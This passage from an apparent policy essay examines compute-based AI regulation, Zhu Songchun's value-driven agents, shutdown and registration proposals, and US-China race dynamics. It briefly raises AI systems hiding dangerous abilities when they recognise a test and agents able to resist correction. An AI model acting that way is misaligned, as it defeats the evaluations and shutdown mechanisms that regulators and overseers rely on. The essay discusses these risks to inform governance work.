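Many rules for advanced AI treat computing power as a sign of danger. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, and computing power has so far been a rough guide to what language models can do.

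Zhu disputes the assumption behind such rules. The Guardian reports that he thinks a misguided approach, rather than a shortage of computing power, mainly holds AI back, and that he recommends small data for big tasks. If he is right, a laboratory with modest computing power could build a dangerous system. A system that used 10²³ operations would reach only 1 per cent of the European threshold. Export controls would not slow its development, and inspectors who counted chips would miss it.

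His own projects suggest that the value-driven route may need more computing power than the slogan implies. According to Hannas and colleagues, the social simulator depends on Wuhan's computing infrastructure and models a virtual society of millions of people. One of the city's centres had a capacity of 400 petaflops, or 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, in September 2024. Working on nothing else, it would need

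10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

to carry out 10²⁵ operations, which is about 290 days. All the city's computing centres together, at the 30 exaflops projected for 2025, would need about four days. These figures ignore differences in how centres and regulators count operations, and they don't show how much capacity the simulator uses. They do show that a project can call itself "small data" and still need a great deal of computing power, because simulated experience takes the place of collected data. Whether a rule would cover it depends on whether regulators count the simulation as part of the training.

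A count of training operations would be more likely to miss a combined system. Giving ValuePlanner its seven weights required no extra training, so the count would include the language model but not the change that made it an agent with standing goals. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could make a similar change on ordinary rented machines.

Zhang Yaqin's proposals, set out in the Tsinghua AIR text, deal with part of this problem. He calls for compulsory registration of systems above certain ability thresholds, including open-source copies and systems derived from them. He also proposes clear red lines, with a quick, safe procedure for shutting down a system and all its copies if it crosses one. Companies and funders working on the most advanced models would spend 10 per cent of their investment on research into the risks. The registration thresholds are based on ability, so they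 would apply to a value-driven agent, a language model or a mixture of both.

Rules based on a system's abilities would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Inspectors can count processors, but they would have to test for dangerous abilities, which a system may hide if it recognises the test. No one can shut down every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Governments could keep thresholds for computing power as a first filter and add tests for smaller systems that act without supervision or control important equipment. Until someone shows that general intelligence can be built with little data, the thresholds will still identify most of the systems that can do the most harm.

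### What a weapons-style programme would mean for a race

In March 2023 Zhu proposed to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference that China raise general intelligence to the level of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the state programme that gave the country nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. *AI proposals at Two Sessions*, a short LessWrong post, reports that he also wanted China to seize the global strategic high ground in technology and industry. He told The Guardian that American academics had always wanted a Manhattan Project for AI and that a centralised Chinese plan was natural. A year after the proposal, he told Global Times that winning "this crucial technological race" was of the greatest importance to the nation and that the key was to train talented people.

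This fits awkwardly with his view that fears of extermination are marketing. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a technology can decide which country is stronger without threatening everyone's survival. But a weapons programme encourages secrecy and speed, and gives the other side a reason to respond in kind. His answer to the problem of control is gradual release, which requires developers to hold an agent back until it has proved safe. A country that believed it was in a decisive race would find that hard to do.

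A race between two different methods could be less intense than a race along the same path. If American companies enlarge language models while China invests in value-driven agents, a new American model need not force a Chinese laboratory to hurry. But each side would find it harder to judge how close its rival was to general intelligence, because it could learn little about the other method from its own work. Governments that cannot measure a rival's progress may assume the worst and cut short their own tests.

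Whether Beijing has accepted Zhu's proposal is uncertain. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, another LessWrong post, says that Western analysts mostly think the Chinese government does not treat AGI as a strategic goal. It notes that a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 did not mention the term, and criticises a researcher who had concluded the opposite from official uses of the ambiguous term 通用人工智能. CSET disagrees, arguing in a commentary that the state is pursuing AGI by several routes at once, including language models, brain-inspired systems and AI that learns from the physical world. Two people close to Zhu told The Guardian that Chinese sources had offered him several hundred million dollars for research since his return. That is a lot of money for one scientist, but it does not amount to a national weapons effort.

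Chinese officials also describe the danger in different ways. State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned in September 2026 that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system and critical infrastructure, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. That concern is a reason to keep up with rivals. Two days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that no country could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should lead, according to PTI. Zeng would go further and create an international body with enforcement powers, because he thinks an arms race would do incalculable harm.

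Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents. Such a channel suits events like the Hugging Face attack, which have a victim and leave evidence. It would be less useful for a value-driven programme that had caused no incident, because the first sign of trouble might come from an agent already able to resist correction.
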